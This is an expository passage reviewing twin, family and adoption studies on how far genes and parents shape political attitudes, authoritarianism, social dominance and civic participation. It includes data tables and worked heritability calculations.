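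Political scientists took little notice of the twin evidence until Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, analysed a very large American sample centred on Virginia. The twins had completed a version of the Wilson–Patterson inventory, which asks respondents to answer yes, no or uncertain to short phrases such as "death penalty". A typical item had answers from about 2,650 identical pairs and 1,750 same-sex fraternal pairs. Alford and colleagues applied Falconer's formulas to each of 28 items, to a conservatism index made from all of them, and to party affiliation.

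| Measure | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Heritability | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School prayer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Property tax | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Death penalty | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Liberals | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
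| Average of 28 items | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Conservatism index | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Combining the items gives a higher heritability than any single item has, as it does for moral foundations and personal values. Alford and colleagues also counted how often each person gave a definite answer instead of "uncertain". This tendency to have opinions at all had a heritability of 0.36, and shared environment explained only 2% of its variance.

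Party affiliation shows nearly the opposite pattern to political opinions. But when the twins said whether they approved of Democrats and Republicans, their answers had an average heritability of 0.31 and a shared-environment share of 0.17, much like their views on other subjects. People apparently get their party affiliation mostly from their families, while genetic differences matter more for their feelings about the parties. Alford and colleagues compare this to religion, where earlier twin studies found that people get their denomination from their families but that religious belief and observance are more heritable.

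Alford and colleagues also use the result for party affiliation to defend the twin method, arguing that a bias that inflates heritability should have inflated it there too. This is a good reply to the objection that identical twins give the same answers to everything. It is less effective against biases that affect opinions in particular, since twins might persuade each other about the death penalty without discussing which party to join. Against this possibility, they cite the 1986 study, in which twins who saw more of each other were not more alike in their attitudes. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) later tested purely environmental explanations for the ideological likeness of twins and found little support for them.

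The Australian data from 1986 include 12 items that match American ones closely enough to compare. Average heritability was 0.32 in the United States and 0.31 in Australia, a similarity that Alford and colleagues stress. But across the 12 items, the American and Australian heritabilities correlate at only about 0.07, so an opinion that is more heritable than most in one country is hardly more likely to be so in the other. Sampling error explains part of this. Still, the evidence that political opinions are about one-third heritable on average is much stronger than the evidence for the heritability of any particular opinion.

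In 2014, according to ScienceNordic, the political scientist Robert Klemmensen and an international team made a larger comparison. They combined nine studies, spanning four decades, of more than 12,000 twin pairs in Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States. In earlier large studies, genetic differences accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation in social and political attitudes. The team used 19 measures of ideology and found genetic influence in every country and period, except on a question that explicitly used the phrase "Left–Right". Perhaps some people treat "left" and "right" as group labels, as they do party names, or are unsure what the words mean.

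The team also searched the DNA of about 11,400 Australians and Swedes for individual variants associated with ideology, but none passed the strict statistical threshold for such searches. The team attributed this to thousands of variants each having a very small effect, which only far larger samples could detect. The result is therefore little evidence as to whether the twin estimates are too high.

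### When genetic influence appears

*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) combined repeated surveys of twins in childhood and adolescence with a single survey of adult twins. In these data, genes had no detectable influence on political attitudes before young adulthood. The influence of the shared environment, which includes parents' efforts to pass on their views, grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among twins who had left their parents' home, and it stayed at about the same level through the rest of adulthood.

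The usual explanation, as with toddlers' empathy, is that people increasingly choose their own surroundings, such as newspapers, friends and causes. A later Australian sample is at least consistent with this. Hatemi, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *The Genetic and Environmental Foundations of Political, Psychological, Social, and Economic Behaviors*, reported ideology correlations of 0.67 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins aged roughly 19 to 31. Falconer's formulas give no shared-environment effect for these correlations. But the sample had no more than 100 identical pairs, so the heritability estimate of 0.74 has a margin of error of nearly 0.40.

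The same Australian study suggests that young adults' political views are already fairly settled. Their scores on identical political items correlated at 0.75 over two years, while the amounts they gave away in a dictator game correlated at only 0.33, although the second game used imaginary money.

The 2009 study has two weaknesses. The children and the adults belonged to different generations, so an apparent effect of age could instead reflect when people grew up. Young people who leave home early may also differ from those who stay. A German team has since done a stronger test that includes several age groups and their parents.

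### Authoritarianism, social dominance and similar spouses

Many political psychologists now study two broad tendencies behind opinions on particular issues. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, obedience and established conventions. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups, especially one's own, rank above others. A person can want strict law and order for everyone without wanting a hierarchy of groups, but the two tendencies often occur together.

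Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, report that earlier twin studies estimated the heritability of authoritarianism at 30% to 50% and the contribution of the shared environment at 10% to 30%. For social dominance, the average estimates were about 30% and 10%. Most of those studies compared only twins, so they could not correct for similarity between the twins' parents.

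A German study published in 2016 combined self-ratings with ratings by people who knew the participants, and corrected for measurement error. Authoritarianism then correlated at 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Falconer's formulas give a heritability of 0.56 and a shared-environment share of 0.32, which looks like a strong influence of upbringing.

But the authoritarianism scores of the twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45. If people choose partners for authoritarianism itself, and its true heritability is 0.88 with no shared environment, the parents' genetic values would correlate at 0.88 × 0.45, or about 0.40. This would raise the genetic correlation between fraternal twins from 0.50 to 0.70, and their authoritarianism scores would correlate at 0.88 × 0.70, or about 0.61, close to the observed 0.60. The parents' similarity could therefore account for the whole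 apparent effect of upbringing.

It could also account for none of it. If couples are alike for purely social reasons, or because they have gradually changed each other's views, the first calculation still holds. Two twin correlations and a spouse correlation fit a heritability of 0.56 about as well as one of 0.88.

Even allowing for similarity between spouses, the twin correlations don't support a high heritability for social dominance. The correlations were 0.66 for identical twins, 0.62 for fraternal twins and 0.42 for parents. With no shared environment, even a heritability of 0.66 would predict a fraternal correlation of only 0.42, far below the observed 0.62. The heritability that fits the data is about 0.08. Falconer's formula gives the same figure, because parents' similarity in a trait barely raises the genetic similarity of fraternal twins when genes have little influence on that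 trait.

A similar check shows some family influence on American party affiliation, whatever the reason for parents' agreement. Only 24 of 543 sets of parents in the Virginia data supported opposite parties. But even if spouses correlated at 0.90, fraternal twins would correlate at about 0.41 if the shared environment had no effect. Their actual correlation was 0.48.

The correction for parents' agreement matters more for general conservatism. Virginia spouses' answers correlated at 0.41 on the average item, ranging from 0.26 for censorship to 0.64 for school prayer. When Alford and colleagues adjusted for this agreement between parents, the heritability of the index rose from 0.43 to 0.53 and the shared-environment share fell from 0.22 to 0.11. Theory predicts changes in this direction, but only 304 pairs had parents with complete answers. The new heritability has a margin of error of about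 0.34, so the rise could easily be chance.

A fuller analysis of the Virginia families is more informative. It covered 29,691 participants, including 14,761 twins, 4,391 of their spouses and 2,360 of their parents (Eaves, Heath and colleagues, *Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality and social attitudes*). *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites heritabilities for conservatism of 0.65 in men and 0.45 in women from this larger group, so the twin data alone probably gave too low a figure for men.

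### What parents and siblings add

Kandler and colleagues collected data from 1,440 German twin families, with 1,198 complete twin pairs, 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. The twins were in three age groups, averaging 15, 21 and 27. Everyone answered four questions on social dominance and four on authoritarianism, such as whether obedience, discipline and virtue are the keys to a good life.

Data on parents and siblings help because different explanations predict different correlations between relatives. Fraternal twins tended to be more alike in authoritarianism than ordinary siblings, which would not be the case if genes alone made relatives alike. Twins must therefore share some influence that other children in the family do not. Likewise, if the family influence consisted only of the twins' friends and schools, it would not make children resemble their parents.

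The researchers fitted all these correlations together in a nuclear twin family model, which splits the shared environment into parts, including what parents pass on to their children by example or teaching and the environment that only twins share. The model also estimates passive gene-environment correlation, which arises when parents supply both the genes for a trait and a home that encourages it.

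Passive gene-environment correlation needs its own share of the variance because it adds variance that comes from neither genes nor the home alone. Children of authoritarian parents are pushed toward authoritarianism by both their genes and their home, while children of easy-going parents are pushed away from it by both. The two groups therefore differ more than they would if genes and homes were independent.

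| Source of differences | Authoritarianism | Social dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Passive gene-environment correlation | 17% | Negligible |
| Non-genetic transmission from parents | Significant | Negligible |
| Environment shared only by twins | Significant | Significant |
| Additive genetic effects | Significant | Significant |
| Non-additive genetic effects | Significant | Negligible |
| Individual environment | 14% | 37% |

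These percentages exclude random measurement error. Total genetic variance was similar for the two traits, which contradicts the very low heritability of social dominance in the 2016 sample. The traits differ most clearly in the role of parents. Kandler and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism concerns cohesion within a group, including the family, so parents express it in religious practice and household rules. Social dominance concerns relations between groups, and a child has fewer chances to see it at home.

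The finding on parents is fairly credible because the 2016 study also found passive correlation for authoritarianism (16%) but not for social dominance. The division of the genetic part is less certain. The model can't estimate both non-additive genetic effects and an environment shared by all siblings at once, and the version with non-additive effects fitted authoritarianism only slightly better than the alternative. One of the two fit measures for the error-corrected models also fell below the level Kandler and colleagues call adequate.

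Before analysing the data, Kandler and colleagues had predicted that genetic variance would rise with age and passive gene-environment correlation would fall. Neither changed significantly for either trait. For authoritarianism, the influence of the environment that only twins share grew from negligible at 15 to significant in the older groups. The researchers suggest that twins talk more about politics once they can vote, or share friends who influence them both.

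This result conflicts with the pattern Hatemi, Funk and colleagues found, but doesn't refute it. Genetic variance in social dominance tended to increase with age, and Kandler and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may have been too small to confirm such a change. They also had to use a simpler model without non-additive effects to compare the age groups. A 2020 study they cite found more genetic variance in left–right orientation among young adults than among adolescents. A rise in early adulthood therefore seems likely for general political orientation, but nobody has shown one for authoritarianism or social dominance.

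Given the growth of the environment that only twins share, a large shared-environment estimate from an older study of twins alone may come partly from the twins' influence on each other or their common friends. It is therefore poor evidence that parents shape their children's politics.

### How much the two tendencies share

In the German families, authoritarianism and social dominance scores correlated at 0.42. Researchers can calculate a genetic correlation between two traits the same way they do for one trait measured at two ages.

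Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic underpinnings of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, found a genetic correlation of 0.78 between the two traits in 1,987 Norwegian twins. The twins were born between 1945 and 1960, according to PsyPost's *Right wing authoritarianism appears to have a genetic foundation*. Nacke and Riemann (2023), in *Two sides of the same coin?*, estimated the correlation at 0.94 in 3,177 German twins and siblings, and attributed 83% of the association between the traits to genes. They used the same national survey as Kandler and colleagues, so the two German studies are not independent.

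Traits with a genetic correlation of 0.94 can still differ substantially. If authoritarianism has a heritability of 0.40 and social dominance one of 0.30, their shared genetic influences would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between the traits. Most of the variation in each trait would still be environmental, and the environmental influences on the two would be largely separate. Two people with the same inherited leaning could therefore differ widely on one trait and only slightly on the other.

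Kleppesto and colleagues also measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Authoritarianism and social dominance had some genetic overlap with openness and agreeableness, but much less than with each other. They also shared more genetic influence with opinions on specific policies, such as deporting an ethnic minority, than the Big Five did. This remained true after the researchers allowed for the genetic influences on personality.

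They conclude that the genetic basis of ideology is largely distinct from that of personality. But the questions may account for some of the difference. Agreeing that certain groups should keep to themselves is already close to stating an opinion on deportation, while saying that you enjoy art or new ideas is much further from it. The ideology questionnaires may therefore overlap with policy opinions because they measure political opinions in a more general form, rather than a deeper cause of them.

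### Twins who differ in schooling

People with more education tend to be less authoritarian. Schooling may be the cause, but genes or family background could also affect both education and politics. Researchers can't assign some people to university and keep others out, so they compare twins who have had different amounts of schooling.

Suppose that, among unrelated people, those with four more years of education score 10 points lower on authoritarianism. If genes and family background explain the whole difference, the better-educated twin in an identical pair should be no less authoritarian than the other. If education explains all of it, identical twins whose education differs by four years should also differ by 10 points. Fraternal twins help show whether genes or family background is the confounder, the outside factor that affects both education and attitudes. They share their family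 background but only about half of the relevant genes, so genetic confounding would tend to make the better-educated fraternal twin less authoritarian, while family confounding would not.

*The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues, 2026) applied this logic to 1,264 Norwegian twins. Genetic confounding accounted for 25% of the association between education and authoritarianism, and confounding by the shared environment for 47%. The remaining 28% could be an effect of education. If it is, four extra years in the invented example would lower the score by 2.8 points instead of 10. The twins' perceptions of their childhood home's wealth explained about a third of the shared-environment confounding. The researchers found no evidence that education reduces authoritarianism by making people feel better off as adults.

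The 28% may include more than the effect of education on attitudes. Whatever made one twin study longer than the other might also have changed her politics directly. For example, an illness could end a girl's education and also make her more fearful. Attitudes might also affect education, if a rebellious twin enjoys university and an obedient one prefers to start work. Eftedal and colleagues therefore describe the remainder as causal effects, environmental confounding that twins don't share, or both.

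Other problems could make the 28% figure too low. If a student persuades her twin to share the opinions she formed while studying, education will have changed both of them, but comparing them will show little difference. Errors in recording education would also weaken the association within pairs, because twins differ less in schooling than strangers do, so the same error is larger relative to the difference between them.

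The combined estimate for genes and family is more reliable than the split between them. Couples tend to resemble each other in both education and politics, so some of the 47% attributed to family may be genetic confounding. This has little effect on the main finding that most of the association comes from factors twins share.

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to score lower on authoritarianism and social dominance, which raises the same question. Ruks, Kandler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* that earlier studies were mostly correlational. They use data from 6,144 German twins to examine how much of the link is due to confounding.

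### How genes could affect opinions about new policies

Opinions on nuclear power had a heritability of 0.26 in the Virginia data, even though evolution can't have prepared people for that question. Alford and colleagues think that many genes together affect how people respond to their surroundings, and that these responses affect which policies appeal to them. They don't think there are genes for particular opinions. Researchers have suggested several ways that genes could influence political opinions.

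The most obvious way genes could influence political attitudes is through temperament. People who enjoy novelty may welcome unfamiliar people and customs, and so favour immigration, while those who dislike change may oppose it. The genetic overlap between openness and authoritarianism supports this, and Lewis and Bates found a similar overlap in 707 pairs of middle-aged American twins (*Common Heritable Effects Underpin Concerns Over Norm Maintenance and In-Group Favoritism*). But the Norwegian results suggest that the Big Five account for only a small part of the genetic influence on political attitudes. Genetic overlap also doesn't show that temperament comes first, because the same genes could affect personality and politics separately.

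A second possibility is that people differ in how readily they perceive threats. According to one influential theory, authoritarian people want order and cohesion because they think their group is in danger, so they dislike outsiders who seem to threaten its customs. Lewis and Bates describe a German experiment in which participants perceived more threat from a fictitious immigrant group when they read that its values differed from their own. In their own study of the 707 pairs, all the genetic influences on authoritarianism also affected in-group favouritism, the preference for people of one's own race, religion or ethnic group.

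This fits the theory, but Lewis and Bates measured attitudes to norms and groups, not how strongly the twins reacted to danger. Their other study estimated a genetic correlation of 0.59 between in-group favouritism and a three-question measure of traditionalism, but it was also inconclusive, because a model with no genetic link between the two fitted about as well. In 2015, Hatemi, Smith and colleagues still considered it an open question whether political attitudes share genetic influences with fear, threat and disgust. Of the suggested routes, this one has the least direct support from twin studies.

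The third route is through the friends and news sources people choose. Kandler and colleagues give the example of young conservatives who choose ones that confirm their views. In this way, a slight inherited leaning could grow into firm opinions on issues that nobody had heard of a generation earlier. This account predicts the appearance of genetic influence after people leave home, but not the steady genetic variance in authoritarianism between ages 15 and 27. Researchers could test it better by recording twins' friends and news sources over several years, to see whether identical twins who live apart choose similar ones before their opinions converge.

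By any of these routes, the effect of genes on an opinion depends on what the issue means locally. Opinions on socialism had a heritability of 0.35 in the American data but only 0.14 in the Australian. Alford and colleagues suggest that "socialism" works more like a party label in Australia, and they also estimate the heritability of party affiliation in the United States at 0.14.

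## Testing the family's influence with adopted children and separated twins

Twin studies measure the family's influence indirectly, as the similarity between twins that genes don't seem to explain. This estimate can be distorted if the twins' parents resemble each other, if genetic effects are non-additive, or if the twins persuade each other. Adoption studies measure the family's influence more directly, because adoptive parents raise the child without passing on their genes, and the birth parents have no part in the upbringing.

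### Expected correlations

Suppose a trait has an additive heritability of 0.40. Parents pass on half of their genes, so genes alone would make a parent and child correlate at 0.20. Suppose too that living with a parent who has the trait adds 0.15 to the correlation, and that the shared environment as a whole accounts for 0.10 of the variance. If nothing else complicates matters, the correlations will be roughly these:

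| Pair | Source of likeness | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and biological child in one home | Half of A, plus the parent's influence | 0.35 |
| Adoptive parent and adopted child | The parent's influence | 0.15 |
| Birth parent and adopted-away child | Half of A | 0.20 |
| Unrelated children adopted into one home | C | 0.10 |
| Identical twins raised apart | A | 0.40 |
| Fraternal twins raised apart | Half of A | 0.20 |

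Researchers estimate heritability by working backwards from such correlations. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.35 leaves 0.20, and doubling that gives the heritability of 0.40. If they also have data on birth parents, they can get a second estimate by doubling the correlation between birth parents and their adopted-away children. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong. As with twins, doubling the correlation doubles the error. With 200 families of each kind, the confidence interval for this heritability would run from about 0.04 to 0.76.

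Adopted children correlate at 0.15 with each parent but at only 0.10 with each other. These figures are compatible because they are on different scales. A correlation between siblings is already a share of the variance, but one between parent and child has to be squared to give a share. An adoptive mother and father who each correlate with the child at 0.15, and who don't resemble each other, together account for only 4.5% of the variance. Adopted children can therefore visibly resemble their adoptive parents even when the shared environment explains little of the variance, which matters when comparing adoption studies with twin studies.

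### Political attitudes after the age of 30

The most useful adoption study of political attitudes is Willoughby and colleagues' *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (2021). They studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, so most of the children had presumably lived away from their parents for at least a decade. They measured seven attitudes: political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism (Association for Psychological Science, *New Research in Psychological Science*).

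Parents and their grown children had strongly correlated attitudes in both kinds of family. Willoughby and colleagues fitted a model to the data and found significant genetic and non-genetic transmission from both parents for most of the seven attitudes. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism. The environment parents provided mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism.

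The Virginia twin data show a similar pattern, with family influence much stronger on party affiliation than on opinions about particular issues. Political orientation is also partly a label that children can pick up at home. But 394 families are too few to rank seven attitudes with confidence. The finding that adoptive parents still matter after 30 is much more secure than the finding that they matter more for egalitarianism than for authoritarianism, for example.

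Adopted children's political attitudes can correlate with their parents' even when twin studies find little or no effect of the shared environment on adults' politics. The shared environment might account for only 5% of the variance, which most twin studies are too small to detect. If all of that came from parents' own attitudes, and mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45, as they did for authoritarianism in Germany, an adopted child's attitudes would still correlate with each parent's at about 0.19. Non-additive genetic effects can also mask a family influence in a twin study, so *Heritability* recommends estimating the shared environment's effect from adoption studies, where they can't mask it.

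Scarr and Weinberg (1981) compared adoptive and biological families in Minnesota and found that teenagers and young adults resembled their parents in authoritarianism much more when they were biologically related. More authoritarian people also tended to have lower verbal ability, so Scarr and Weinberg suggested that part of what children inherited was verbal ability rather than the attitude itself. Their questionnaire may have exaggerated this link, because it counted agreement with each of its sweeping statements as authoritarian, and people who read less critically may agree more readily.

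Abrahamson, Baker and Caspi (2002) followed adopted and non-adopted children in Colorado between the ages of 12 and 15. They used the Wilson–Patterson inventory, as Alford and colleagues had in Virginia, and found that both genes and the shared environment influenced conservatism. For religious attitudes, they found a strong family influence but no genetic one. The genetic effect on conservatism is hard to reconcile with the study by Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, who found no genetic influence before young adulthood. The religious results are easier to reconcile with those from Minnesota, because teenagers usually go to their parents' church or don't go at all, while people over 30 decide for themselves.

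### Running for office in Sweden

Swedish registers contain information about adoptees' birth parents, which most adoption studies lack. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, used these registers to find out why politicians' children so often become politicians. They followed 10,141 adoptees and nearly two million other Swedes, all born between 1960 and 1980, through ten elections from 1982 to 2014. They recorded whether each person, or a parent, had ever stood as a candidate.

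Among people raised by their biological parents, 2.27% had stood at least once. Having a parent who had stood raised the chance by 5.4 percentage points. For adoptees, Oskarsson and colleagues estimated two effects at once:

chance of standing = baseline + *a* (if a birth parent stood) + *b* (if an adoptive parent stood)

Here *a* measures the effect of everything before birth, and *b* the effect of everything after it. If adoptees are otherwise like other children, *a* and *b* should add up to the effect of a parent in an ordinary family. The estimates were 3.5 and 3.4 points, and their sum of 6.9 is not significantly different from the 5.4 points for ordinary families.

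| Parent who stood for office | Effect of birth parent (percentage points) | Effect of adoptive parent (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Either parent | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Father | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Mother | 1.4 (not significant) | 5.9 |

The even split is only a best guess because, even in registers this large, just 153 of the birth fathers and 220 of the birth mothers had ever stood for office. If about 7% of their children did so too, the estimate for birth parents depends on roughly 25 people. Its confidence interval runs from about 1 to 6 percentage points. The difference between birth fathers and birth mothers is also small enough to be due to chance.

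The researchers ruled out some explanations. Swedish men used to take tests for military service, and neither their cognitive ability nor a psychologist's rating of traits related to leadership explained the effect of birth parents. The child's education didn't explain the effect of adoptive parents. That effect was strong between adoptive mothers and daughters, which suggests that girls who saw their mothers run for office took them as role models.

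The study measured whether people stood for office, which is not itself a value. More than 80% of the candidacies were for municipal councils, and a person may stand because she cares about the town, because she likes influence or because a local party is short of candidates. The study is stronger evidence that both biological and adoptive parents can affect public activity than that either affects what people believe.

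Voting is closer to a civic attitude. *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting* (Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson, 2014) found that birth parents' turnout still predicted whether Swedish adoptees voted at around age 40, and that birth and adoptive parents contributed about equally. In a 2022 follow-up covering three national elections, the estimated effect of upbringing was about twice that of factors before birth. The effect of upbringing was largest at age 18, and that of birth parents at 50. In Minnesota, however, adoptive parents' voting did not significantly predict whether their grown children voted, though the sample was small and voting was self-reported.

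### Where real adoptions fall short

Adoption agencies don't place children at random. If they place children of educated, politically active parents in similar homes, the children will resemble their adoptive parents partly for genetic reasons. In the example at the start, a correlation of 0.20 between a birth parent and the adoptive parent would add about 0.04 to the child's correlation with the adoptive parent.

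Swedish social workers probably did some matching of this kind. Oskarsson and colleagues got essentially the same results when they controlled for many recorded characteristics of the parents, or when they used only children whose two sets of parents lived in different counties. In Minnesota, matching was harder because many adoptees came from abroad with little information about their origins.

Adoptive families also vary less than other families. Agencies turn away applicants who seem poor, violent or unstable, and few people apply unless they badly want a child. If the spread of adoptive parents' scores on some trait is 30% narrower than in the general population, a true correlation of 0.20 between parent and child will fall to about 0.14. Stoolmiller argued in 1999 that this problem had led adoption researchers to seriously underestimate the family's influence. In 2007 McGue and colleagues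 tested this in a Minnesota sample of adoptive families and found that the narrower range had little effect on how alike adoptive siblings were in intelligence, delinquency or drug use, but they didn't test values.

Effects expressed in percentage points or scale points, like the Swedish ones, are less sensitive than correlations to a narrow range of homes. But no statistical method can recover the effect of kinds of homes that are missing from the sample. If only severe neglect stunts a child's concern for others, and agencies keep children out of neglectful homes, an adoption study will find no effect of neglect.

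Two further problems concern birth parents. A birth mother provides the prenatal environment as well as half of the genes, so if she drank heavily or was under great stress while pregnant, any lasting effect on the child will look genetic. Birth fathers are a useful check because they contribute only genes, apart from any effect they have on the mother. In Sweden the estimate was larger for fathers than for mothers, so there is no sign that the prenatal environment was responsible. The second problem is the care children received before placement. Most of the Swedish children joined their adoptive families between 3 and 12 months of age, and the Minnesota adoptees at 4.7 months on average, so some effects of early care could be mistaken for inheritance.

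Oskarsson and colleagues also point out that adopted children may feel less close to their parents than other children do, and closeness helps parents pass on their politics. If so, the likeness between adoptive parents and children understates parents' influence in ordinary families. Matching biases the estimate of family influence upwards, while the narrow range of adoptive families and any emotional distance bias it downwards. Nobody knows the net effect for political attitudes, but given the downward biases, the influence found in Minnesota is probably real.

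### Callousness and sociability in young adoptees

There is very little adoption research on kindness or generosity. The closest evidence comes from the Early Growth and Development Study, an American project that follows children adopted at or soon after birth, along with their adoptive parents and birth mothers.

Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied callous-unemotional behaviour, which means showing little guilt, affection or concern for others, in 561 adoptive families. Birth mothers with a more antisocial history had children who behaved more callously at 27 months, although most of these mothers had little or no contact with the child. Callous behaviour was less common when adoptive mothers had often responded to the child at 18 months with praise and encouragement. Among the children whose adoptive mothers did this most, the link with the birth mother's history was weaker.

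That last result would be a gene-environment interaction, and it needs confirmation because such findings often fail to replicate. The two main effects are more believable because they don't depend on the interaction.

In another analysis from the same project, Elam and colleagues followed 316 children from 27 months to four and a half years. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a systematic review, gives the results as standardised effects, roughly on the same scale as correlations. Birth mothers with little drive to seek rewarding experiences had toddlers with little interest in other people (0.17). Adoptive parents were then more hostile to these toddlers, and children with hostile parents were more disruptive with other children (0.11 to 0.28).

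Knafo and Plomin's twin data on discipline could not show whether harsh parenting makes children less helpful. Adoptive parents and their children share no genes that could make the parent hostile and the child disruptive. A child's inherited temperament can still provoke the hostility, as it apparently did here, so the finding is good but not conclusive evidence that hostility worsens disruptive behavior. A related study of 361 adopted children found that both inheritance and harsh parenting affected self-control (its abstract appears in National Affairs' *Born and Raised*).

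An effect of 0.17 corresponds to only about 3% of the variance. It probably understates genetic influence, because the researchers measured one trait in the mother and a different one in the child. More importantly, all these children were under five, an age at which twin studies also find a strong family influence on empathy and helping, so the adoption results confirm something few people disputed. We don't know whether adoptive parents' warmth still affects how much their children help others at 30, and we can't infer it from the political studies.

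### Twins who grew up apart

Identical twins raised in different homes should be the simplest test. If the homes are unrelated, any similarity between the twins comes from genes or the womb, and their correlation is the heritability, including non-additive genetic effects. There is no need to subtract the fraternal-twin correlation and double the difference.

The largest American project of this kind was the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, led by Thomas Bouchard. In 1990 Waller and colleagues used it to study religious interests, attitudes and values on five scales. Their sample included 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs raised apart and several hundred pairs raised together, and they attributed about half of the variance on each scale to genes. Bouchard and colleagues reported the same year that identical twins' scores on a traditionalism scale correlated at about 0.5, whether the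 twins had grown up together or apart. McCourt and colleagues (1999) also estimated the heritability of authoritarianism at about half.

With 53 pairs, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.68. A larger concern is how separate the twins were. The Minnesota twins were separated at five months on average and reunited about 30 years later, but they had spent an average of about two years in contact before they were tested. Some came forward after press coverage of other reunited twins, and pairs who are strikingly alike may be more likely to find each other and volunteer. In older studies, relatives had often raised one or both twins, sometimes in the same town. Two sisters raised by different aunts in the same Lutheran village would probably have similar views on religion whatever their genes.

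Fraternal twins raised apart offer a partial check, because they too are the same age, shared a womb and may have met before the tests. If identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins raised apart at 0.35, additive genes alone can't explain both correlations, because they would put the fraternal one at 0.25. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.30, and the remaining 0.20 of the identical twins' correlation comes from circumstances common to both kinds of pair.

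Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart"*, objects that Bouchard and colleagues left the fraternal twins out of their 1990 report on IQ. He argues that the two kinds of twins did not differ significantly in the fuller data, published later. Bouchard rejected his analysis in a reply the following year. With samples this small, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that genes don't matter. But Joseph is right that the identical pairs alone can't rule out the other explanations, and the religious study is stronger than the IQ report because it included both kinds of twins.

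### Why adoption studies find lower heritability

Twin and adoption studies fairly consistently find that both genes and parents influence political attitudes, but their estimates of how much genes influence personality differ. *Heritability of personality* (2015) pooled 62 independent results from more than 100,000 people and found an average heritability of 0.40. The average was 0.47 in twin studies and only 0.22 in family and adoption studies.

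Individual adoption studies have found even less resemblance between relatives. Loehlin, Horn and Willerman (1981), in *Personality Resemblance in Adoptive Families*, gave personality tests to members of 300 Texan families. The typical correlation was below 0.10 for both biological and adoptive relatives. A parent–child correlation of 0.10 implies a heritability of at most 0.20. Joseph also cites a 1998 study of 240 adoptees that found no correlation between their personalities and those of their birth parents.

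One explanation is that much of the genetic influence is non-additive, and so makes identical twins alike without making children much like their parents. An additive share of 0.22 and a non-additive share of 0.25 would produce both averages, 0.22 and 0.47. Byrnes favours this explanation for personality in *Heritability*, and notes that it makes likeness drop off unusually fast as relatives become more distant.

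The rival explanation is that twin studies overestimate heritability. If special treatment or their influence on each other raised the correlation between identical twins by 0.125, Falconer's formula would turn a true heritability of 0.22 into 0.47. Identical twins raised apart can help to test this, since they should correlate at 0.47 if the first explanation is right and at 0.22 if the second is. In Minnesota, their correlations on personality scales averaged about 0.5. A 1988 Swedish study found a correlation of only about 0.3 for extraversion, well below that for Swedish twins raised together. Both explanations may therefore be partly true.

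Differences in age could also account for some of the gap. Twins are always tested at the same age, while parents are a generation older than their children, and some genes may affect personality at 20 but not at 50. If the genetic correlation between those ages were 0.70, a true heritability of 0.40 would appear as 0.28 in a study of parents and children. Loehlin and colleagues also had to use different tests for the two generations, which would lower the correlations further. Testing siblings at the same age would avoid this problem.

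Family studies without adoptees have the opposite bias. They can't separate genes from upbringing, so any influence parents have on their children's personality makes heritability look too high. This makes the low figure of 0.22 harder to dismiss.

These explanations need not apply to values, and the twin correlations suggest that they don't apply to all values equally. The low fraternal correlation for benevolence in German children points to non-additive genetic effects. The correlations for conservatism in Virginia show no sign of such effects, although similarity between spouses or a shared home could hide them. A twin estimate for concern for others may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly kindness passes genetically from parents to children, even if it is right about how much genes matter in total.

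## Checking twin estimates against measured DNA

Twin and adoption studies estimate genetic influence from family relationships, without examining anyone's DNA. Researchers can now also measure DNA and look for variants associated with a trait. For personality, DNA studies confirm that genetic differences matter, but the measured variants account for only about 10% of the variance, while twin studies attribute 30% to 60% to genetic differences. Geneticists call this gap missing heritability. How far we should trust the twin estimates for empathy and values depends partly on what causes it.

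### How a genome-wide association study works

In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers used small samples to test a few genetic variants that seemed biologically relevant, such as one in a gene that regulates serotonin. Nearly all the findings failed to replicate, according to *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025).

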